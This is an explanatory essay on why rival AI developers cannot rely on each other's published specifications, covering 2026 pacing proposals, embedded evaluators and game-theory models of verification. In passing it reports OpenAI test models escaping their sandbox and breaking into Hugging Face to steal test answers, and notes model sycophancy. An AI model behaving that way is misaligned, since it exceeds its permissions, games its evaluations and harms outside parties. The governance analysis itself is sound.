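# Verifying AI development between rival companies: why published specifications are not enough

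## What AI companies publish, and why verification became an issue in 2026

In AI governance, verification means establishing whether a company's claim about its own conduct is true, using evidence the company cannot simply make up. It is most needed among frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies compete hard, but during 2026 many of their employees came to think the companies might all have to slow down together at some point. Because slowing down alone is expensive, a company considering it will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and it mostly has to rely on what they publish.

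### Specifications

A specification is a public document in which a developer says how its models should behave or how it will manage their risks.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes the Model Spec as "a document which defines how we want our AI models to behave". It covers, for instance, whose instructions a model should follow when those of OpenAI, a software developer and a user conflict. OpenAI published the first version in 2024 and has revised it substantially since then, as models gained abilities and users sent in their views. Anthropic's counterpart, which it calls a constitution, describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have.

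Safety frameworks cover the company's own conduct. The developer promises that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, it will have specific safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. By the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, more than 16 frontier companies had committed to following similar plans. The highest risk tier in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "critical", and according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the company has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls.

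The Model Spec mainly describes what users and developers can expect from a product. Competitors have more reason to care about a pledge to pause, like the last one, because it indicates when OpenAI will stop, and so potentially when they could also stop without falling behind.

### One promise, four ways of treating it

Suppose company A promises not to train a larger model until its current one passes test X. Company B, a competitor, is deciding whether to rely on that promise and hold back its own next model.

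When company A publishes a promise on its website, company B learns what A says it intends to do. This is useful because B can publicly hold A to the promise if B finds out that A has broken it. But B can't learn from the promise what A is doing.

Some months later A announces that its model passed test X in March and that training of the successor began in April. This is reporting, which gives B a dated claim about A's conduct, but A wrote the claim and decided what to include. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged this in September 2026, saying that although Anthropic's risk reports and model cards (the documents that accompany the release of a model) run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily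 a complete one.

Some of the omissions have reasonable explanations. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its examples of commercially sensitive material are training information and compute, the computing work used to train or run a model. This is a problem for B, because compute records are about the best possible evidence of whether A has started on a larger model.

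Evaluation begins when someone examines the model, or the company's reasoning about it, and reaches their own judgement. An evaluator could run test X again, or ask whether passing it shows anything worth knowing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the reasoning in part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, which is weaker than finding that the risk is high. An outside evaluator can thus contradict a company in public, which self-reporting cannot do. But METR worked from the report and from non-public material that Anthropic gave it. An evaluator in the same position at company A could re-run test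 X and confirm the pass, but could not tell B whether A had started the bigger model in January in a data centre the evaluator had never heard of.

Verifying that A kept the promise requires two findings. The first is that the model that passed test X was the one A uses, and not a version prepared for the test. The second is that no larger training run began before the pass. The second seems much harder to establish because it concerns something that did not happen, so the evidence has to cover all of A's computing, including any part A would prefer not to mention. The evidence also has to reach B through a verifier (any person, body or device that carries out the check) whose findings A cannot write or edit.

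Evaluation and verification are activities rather than types of institution, and the same organisation can do both. Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) moves evaluation some way towards verification by proposing that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims.

### How the demand for checks arose

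Calls to slow AI development go back at least to 2023. The calls in 2026 differed from earlier ones because they came from inside the leading companies and included a condition about proof.

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The report says the technology has not reached that point but warns that it could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. It gave few specifics, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* observed, but offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*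 quotes Anthropic as saying that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The company wanted systems that would let developers confirm that others had really slowed, and that would stop a bad actor from using a joint slowdown to get ahead in secret.

An outsider cannot tell from the wording alone whether Anthropic's offer is sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down, and a promise conditional on a system nobody has built does not require Anthropic to do anything for now. But a company that did want to slow down, and feared that its rivals would keep going, would have to attach much the same condition.

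On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of their test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face had independently detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the internal testing.

Several outside safety experts believed that the break-in might have crossed into OpenAI's "critical" tier, the level at which the company has pledged to pause, Nolan reported. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.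 A competitor who wanted to know that July whether the critical tier had been reached, and how far the pause went, had to rely on OpenAI's own account and on outsiders' guesses.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require, but did not yet ask anyone to pace development. They argued that the effort was needed because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The world today, they wrote, "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

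The list of signatories was unusual for such a competitive industry. It included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy of the list from the first day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the list had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

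Nearly half of the statement's first-day signatures came from a single company. A rough count quoted by thezvi, using staff totals from LinkedIn, put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. The statement is therefore better evidence of the views of prominent researchers than of the workforce as a whole. thezvi also noted that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. If each company slows down only on condition that the others do, one absent competitor could matter more than several hundred extra signatures from companies already represented.

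Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, called in a comment for stronger transparency about training, internal use of models and safeguards as a start, since the public and policymakers cannot decide anything without information. But Wolfe said that "transparency alone won't solve an international race" and that the capacity for credible, verifiable coordination was missing. Outside experts similarly told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down by itself, and that the developers would like neutral, government-backed arrangements that can confirm a slowdown is happening and bind everyone at the same time.

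On 3 September, state legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California appealed to the companies themselves. All five had led the passage of frontier AI safety laws in their states. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged all frontier developers to set up at once a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that they would negotiate jointly and that third parties could verify independently. The legislators did not mean it to replace government action, but they argued that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act and that the companies had the expertise to begin without them. Verifiability, previously a hope, became a requirement in their proposal, but they did not specify who the third parties would be, what they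 would examine, or what would happen to a company that failed.

Amodei supplied part of an answer nine days later. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for having changed his mind about slowing down. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build the next generation. And the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that more capable models with a similar disposition could do catastrophic damage. He was careful to say that pacing does not mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

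1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators, members of an outside organisation who work inside the company, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the way models are trained as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to be legally difficult without government support.
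3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. Amodei called it the key step for the "verifiability" of any pacing commitment, and pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The claim is plausible, because an evaluator who sits among the engineers has a fair chance of noticing what a company leaves out of its reports. But the evaluators inside Anthropic could be entirely satisfied while OpenAI heard little of what they found, or did not believe it.

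Rivals initially welcomed the proposal. Altman replied the same day, calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and adding "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race was a recipe for the worst outcomes, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all and pointed out that the person proposing the slowdown ran the leading company. A competitor might share that worry out of self-interest, since a slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage.

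By mid-October, a team from METR had begun work inside Anthropic, and several developers had promised the White House in an AI accord that they would work with outside auditors or evaluators. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws requiring embedded evaluators and setting speed limits on recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Company A may therefore soon have outsiders on its premises who can see much of what it does. Company B still has to decide what it would need to see before relying on A's promise, and whether to hold back its own larger model, which would hurt it immediately.

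## The coordination problem between competing developers

Before company B holds back its larger model, it has to consider how likely company A is to hold back too, and what B would gain by racing ahead if A did. Better information about A may not reduce B's temptation to race ahead. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows when checking on a rival is enough.

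### A single decision

Suppose A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pace or race. B's payoffs are:

| | A paces | A races |
|---|---|---|
| **B paces** | a = 4 | b = −2 |
| **B races** | c | d = 1 |

A higher number means a better outcome for B, given its profits, market position and the chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including B. A has the same payoffs with the roles reversed. If both pace, they get time to make their models safe and neither falls behind, which is worth 4. If both race, neither gets ahead and the risks are greater, so B gets only 1. Pacing alone is worst for B, at −2, because B loses customers and researchers while A keeps building risky models.

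The remaining payoff, c, is what B gets by racing while A holds back. If c = 3, B prefers pacing with A to racing ahead of it, perhaps because its managers fear what a hastily built model of their own might do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will.

How confident is enough? Let p be the probability, in B's judgement, that A will pace. Pacing gives B an average of 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2. Racing gives it 3p + 1(1 − p), or 2p + 1. Pacing is at least as good when 6p − 2 ≥ 2p + 1, so B needs p to be at least 0.75. In general:

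p ≥ (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

Here d − b is what B loses by pacing if A races, and a − c is what B gains by pacing if A paces too. B could lose 3 or gain 1, so it must be at least 75 percent confident that A will pace before it does the same. If B is only 60 percent confident, it will race, even though it would prefer that both companies pace. A may be racing for the same reason. Credible evidence that raised B's confidence to 80 percent would lead it to pace without any law or fine.

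Now suppose that c = 5. If A paces, B gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If A races, B gets 1 by racing and −2 by pacing. B does better by racing in either case, and so does A, so they both race and get 1 each instead of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse when all defect than when all cooperate. The formula now gives a required confidence of 1.5, or 150 percent, which is impossible. Even with proof that A was pacing, B would still race, because it would get 5 instead of 4.

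Information can still help in the dilemma, but it has to reach the other company. B has a reason to hold back only if A is likely to find out when B races and can then respond.

### The same decision every month

AI companies make this choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B agree to pace, and then face the c = 5 dilemma again every month. Either could race in secret. If B does, A catches it with probability q each month. Once A catches B, both companies race permanently from the following month.

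B's decision also depends on how much it cares about the future. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight B gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. δ is low if B is impatient or thinks the race will end soon. If B cares about every month equally but sees a 10 percent chance each month that the race will end, its δ is 0.9 and it expects the race to last ten months. Under the same assumption of equal care, a δ of 0.7 corresponds to a little over three months.

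By cheating this month B gains c − a, which is 1. If A catches it, B will get d where it would have had a, a loss of 3 in every later month. Weighting those months by δ, δ², δ³ and so on and adding them up gives a total loss of (a − d)δ/(1 − δ), or 27 when δ is 0.9. Cheating doesn't pay if q times this loss is at least as large as the immediate gain. Rearranging gives the detection rate that the agreement needs:

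q ≥ (c − a)(1 − δ) / (δ(a − d))

Cheating for longer doesn't change the answer, because B faces the same calculation every month until A catches it. The table gives the minimum monthly detection rates for a modest prize (c = 5) and a decisive lead (c = 20).

| | δ = 0.9 (about ten months) | δ = 0.7 (about three months) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 5 | 4% | 14% |
| c = 20 | 59% | more than 100% |

With a modest prize and a fairly long race, very weak detection is enough to deter cheating. At a 4 percent chance of detection each month, A would take about two years on average to catch B if B cheated the whole time. The threat still works because B would risk losing 27 to gain 1.

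When a decisive lead is at stake, the same agreement needs a 59 percent chance of detection every month, and if the race is also short, no detection rate is high enough. Even if A catches every violation at the end of the month, B has already had a month of racing alone. That month is worth 16 more to B than pacing, while all its later losses together come to only 7 when δ is 0.7. A company has little future cooperation to lose if it expects the race to end soon, and it may accept losing that cooperation if it expects an enormous prize. A shorter detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery by the others, could still help. If A found out within days, B might have to stop before it had gained much.

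All these numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the payoffs, so it would be a mistake to design an inspection scheme around the 4 percent. The model also assumes that A never wrongly accuses an honest company and that the prize is the same size each month, whereas a real lead in AI might build up. The finding that the required detection rate rises with the prize and falls as the companies put more weight on the future is more trustworthy than the figures.

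There is another reason to want more than the minimum. The detection formula shows only that B would not cheat on a partner it knew to be honest. It doesn't contain b, the cost of pacing alone, which B will certainly be thinking about if it isn't sure of A. Suppose each company has to settle on one of two plans at the start: pace until it catches the other cheating, or race in secret throughout. The confidence B needs is then

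p ≥ (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b) + δq(a − d)/(1 − δ))

This is the earlier confidence formula with an extra term for the future losses that B risks by cheating. For c = 5 and δ = 0.9, it comes to 3/(2 + 27q). At the minimum detection rate of just under 4 percent, B must be certain that A will pace before it will pace too. At a detection rate of 10 percent, B needs to be 64 percent confident, and at 50 percent, only 19 percent. Repetition with some detection thus turns the dilemma into an assurance game, and better detection reduces how much the companies must trust each other to pace. Pacing still isn't guaranteed, because both companies will race if each is sure that the other will.

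### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the same kind of model to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They asked whether companies would invest enough in safety while competing, and counted a company as cooperating if it kept that investment at an acceptable level. In their model, as in B's decision above, cooperating is rational when it has a higher average payoff than defecting, given how likely the other company is to cooperate.

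"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate (p). The others correspond to the four payoffs: a large gain from cooperating together (a), a small loss from cooperating alone (b), a small advantage from exploiting a company that cooperates (c), and a large shared loss if everybody defects (d). In the assurance game with c = 3, improving any one of these payoffs by two points reduces the confidence B needs from 75 to 50 percent, whether by raising a to 6, raising b to 0, lowering c to 1 or lowering d to −1.

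Verification isn't the only way to get companies to pace their development. Customers who pay more for safe products make cooperating more profitable, and liability for harm makes defecting less profitable. Askell and colleagues think such pressures are the most plausible reason drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety. They expected the pressures on AI companies to be weaker, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and partly because much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it.

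Trust and incentives also affect each other. If B can see that cooperating has become more attractive to A, B has more reason to expect A to cooperate, which makes cooperating more attractive to B as well. The same process can run in reverse, so Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness, to keep one misreading from starting a cycle of distrust. The monthly model allows no forgiveness, because a single violation ends the pacing permanently.

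Askell and colleagues thought that one-off games tend to make people too pessimistic, because real companies interact repeatedly and can build trust or retaliate. But they added in a footnote that very rapid progress might make AI development more like a one-off game. That footnote looks more important now than it probably did in 2019. If AI progress has sped up as much as Amodei believes, then companies have fewer months in which to reward each other's restraint (a lower δ in the monthly model), and a secret head start could be worth much more (a higher c).

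The severity of the problem depends heavily on the value of being first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged assuming at least a moderate advantage. In many industries, late entrants do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that were true of AI, c would be low and companies would have much less reason to race.

Real cooperation isn't binary. A company can slow down a little, or break an agreement without intending to, and its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has complied. This is a serious gap in the monthly model, because the detection rate q is undefined until A and B agree on what counts as racing.

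### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing whether it complies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason for companies to be careful about how much they tell each other, even if distrust is the problem. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2.

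Unlike a single cautious developer, the teams also care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity. A team with zero enmity is just as happy for a rival to succeed, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and an upper limit on capability of 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as cutting corners. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the formulas give no chance of disaster. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's.

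Public knowledge is dangerous here because it lets teams see when the race is close. A leader who knows it is ahead by 0.3 can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Teams that don't know their relative positions can't cut safety in response to a close race.

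The result has exceptions. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, it can be safer for all teams to know everyone's capability than for each team to know only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and an upper limit of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if the teams know everyone's capability and 78 percent if each knows only its own. Having no information is safer still, at 50 percent.

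The teams in the model learn about each other's capability. They can't learn whether a rival has kept an agreement, because the model has no agreements, so its result is not an argument against verification. Information about capability could frighten B into cutting corners, for example if B learns that A's best model is only three weeks behind its own. A report that A has not started a training run above the agreed size gives B information about compliance. In the assurance game, such a report raises B's confidence in A, and in the repeated dilemma, the chance of losing it deters A from cheating.

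A verifier should therefore try to report compliance while revealing as little as possible about capability. It can't separate the two completely. If B learns that A has stayed below a training limit, B also learns something about how strong A's models can be. If A has to stop because its model reached a dangerous threshold, everyone learns that A reached it. Complete secrecy isn't a good alternative, since Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

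### More than two companies

The competing developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX. If B is one of these five, it has four rivals. Suppose that a single racing rival would leave B as badly off as if it had paced alone, and that B treats each rival's decision as independent. To be 75 percent confident that all four will pace, B has to be about 93 percent confident in each of them. This is probably too pessimistic, because the companies watch each other, and evidence that two are pacing makes it more likely that the others will. Even so, B needs more confidence in each rival as the group grows.

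Armstrong and colleagues also found that more competitors usually mean more danger. With enmity held at 1 and the limit on capability at 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent when nobody knows any team's capability, and from 42 to 67 percent when everyone knows every team's. The effect can reverse when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks, and they are less likely to win against many others.

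If one company refuses to join, the outcome in which everybody paces is no longer available, and the others have to work out how quickly the outsider could catch up. Suppose it is six months behind and continues at full speed. It would draw level in six months if the others halted completely, or in a year if they slowed to half speed. An outsider that is well behind therefore limits how long the others can pace, but needn't stop them from starting. If the outsider is already level, the others are in much the same position as B when it paces alone.

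Anthropic warned in its June report that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. It argued that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. In *America First*, mtslive questioned the premise behind calls for global coordination, that China might otherwise overtake the United States, and suggested that the United States might be able to pace development by itself if only American companies can build frontier models. The argument therefore depends on the size of the American lead, which is again a fact about capability, and information about capability can do harm as well as good.

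### The dispute over which game the companies are in

Axios called the position of the AI companies a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. That description also fits an assurance game, in which a company would rather that all slow down than all race, and slowing down alone is its worst outcome. The two games differ in whether a company would rather race when it knows the others are slowing down, and most public statements don't address this.

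Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote when signing the July employees' statement that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally, in a comment reproduced by thezvi. Sam Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Gao's remark implies that pacing alone puts a developer at a disadvantage, and Altman's implies that pacing together is better for everyone than racing together. Both claims hold whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

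Anthropic's June report contains evidence for both sides. Its offer to slow down if rivals verifiably did the same fits an assurance game. But the report also says that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever continued while the others paused could take the lead. That is the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, with a large c. The two passages are consistent if Anthropic trusts its own preference for pacing but worries about everyone else's. A company in that position needs verification both to learn whether its rivals are pacing and to give them a reason to continue.

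Amodei has argued that the incentives are better than they look. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts recruits and sometimes customers, and its competitors copy the practice to win them back. He described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and said those companies almost always became more interested in it. If this effect is strong, it reduces both what a company loses by pacing alone and what it gains by racing alone. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of hiring, and copying a popular safety practice is likely to be a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model for several months. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is real, though he also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its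 lead for its mission.

Some of the companies' behaviour in August looked like cooperation without an agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull among the leading developers to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. In an assurance game, a shared scare such as the Hugging Face break-in could cause such a lull by making each company more confident that the others would be careful. But there are more ordinary explanations. Siegler noted that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and a company can release nothing for a month while training as fast as ever.

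By September Altman was speaking much more like someone in an assurance game. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported him saying that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he thought the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, was less hopeful and thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

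The companies may not all face the same payoffs. Karpf observed that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to go public when Amodei called for pacing. Pacing together is worth more to a leader than to a company that hopes to overtake it. Suppose that c is 3 for the leader and 5 for the follower. If they decide only once, the follower races whatever the leader does, and the leader, knowing this, races too, so one company's incentives can prevent pacing even when the other sincerely wants it.

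Antitrust law can also change the game, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from working together on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate. If legal risk reduced the value of pacing together from 4 to 2 while c stayed at 3, an assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

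Even companies that all want to pace AI development have to agree on how. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one. A limit on training might suit a company with efficient methods and hurt one whose main advantage is its supply of chips, so companies arguing over the rule can also be arguing over who will be ahead when it ends.

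B can't tell which game A is in from what A says. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's June report came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere. But a company that secretly preferred to race alone would also call for everyone to slow down, because it could race alone only if the others believed it and did so.

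## Why a published specification does not settle the problem

Company A's motives would matter less to company B if A's published promises gave B good reason to rely on them. The argument that they don't has five steps:

1. Restraint is costly to a company whose rivals do not share it.
2. Before it holds back, a company therefore needs grounds to believe that its rivals are complying.
3. A specification states what its author intends to do. It is not evidence of what the author does.
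4. The author can change, interpret or suspend the specification alone.
5. Publishing specifications therefore does not give rivals the grounds they need.

The argument is strongest when companies would lose a lot by holding back and could easily hide a breach. It is weaker when they already nearly trust each other, because a small increase in confidence may then be enough.

### The cost of holding back alone

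In November 2026 Anthropic unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is better evidence that a company will sometimes give up sales for safety than that restraint costs it nothing. Pausing general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training new models or using them in its own research, which may matter more to competitors if, as Amodei believes, AI increasingly helps to build its own successors.

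Delaying development is also harder for a company that has no lead over its rivals. Under the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it would not apply if Anthropic believed it was level with its rivals.

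Anthropic had already warned in this policy in February, as it did again in June, that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The conclusion suits a company that wants to keep going, though that doesn't make it wrong. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

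### Whether a company needs evidence about its rivals

A company needs evidence about its rivals if its decision to hold back depends on what they do. It doesn't need any if it would hold back anyway, and evidence alone won't stop a company that prefers to race whatever its rivals do. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and to delay development until it can, if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained.

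Anthropic's promise does not apply without the evidence. Anthropic warned that it would often know too little about its rivals to tell whether the condition was met, and would have to use its judgement. A competitor could therefore take excellent precautions and still fail to trigger the promise because it could not prove it had taken them.

Even without an inspector, B might reasonably infer that A is pacing if A has no spare chips or if pacing is plainly in A's interest. But such inferences are least reliable when a secret head start would be most valuable.

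### From the document to the company's conduct

A promise can fail at several points between the published text and the facts that a rival cares about.

A company may train a model on something other than its specification. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily), which went against OpenAI's own specification. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI attributed the problem to how it had weighted feedback signals. Training can therefore depart from a specification without anyone intending it. Before AI can automate much of its research, Anthropic aims to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training data or processes "out of line with the public Constitution", but rivals can't search those logs.

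Even faithful training may not produce the intended behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues split the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements, used GPT-4.1 to generate 20 test prompts for each, and gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers. In their main measure, a developer's own model both answered the prompts and judged the answers. They reasoned that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by that developer's own standard. Anthropic's models complied 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent.

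The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and the models are now well out of date. Some failures also resulted from the wording of the rules. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required models to try to prevent it but give only generic advice, so the judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR.

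Anyone with access to a released model can run a test like this, so B doesn't need A's permission, but B can't test a model that A keeps to itself. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, and a company that pauses releases while it continues training will have more unreleased models. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models, but they cover an internal model only if it carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research or Anthropic decides that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models.

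Anthropic's reports come out every three to six months. Since July, each report has only had to describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, according to the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If Anthropic started using a model internally the day after that date, the model might not appear in a regular report for about seven months, although the company also makes off-cycle updates. That is a long delay if companies are competing over a lead of a few months.

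A company may also know things that it can't safely publish. Until July, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some information may be "both material to our risk assessment and highly sensitive". The public version may therefore omit facts relevant to the risk that many of Anthropic's own staff can't see either. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that AI companies are among those who lack information about each other's capabilities and risks.

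### What the compliance scores measure

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether they kept them. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

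The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all scored at least 60 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

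A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Wang and colleagues pointed out that companies may have good reasons to keep their security practices secret, and that some of the signatories largely don't develop models. The White House had also created no mechanism to monitor compliance. A rival therefore couldn't tell from the scores whether a company had broken its promise or had kept it without saying so.

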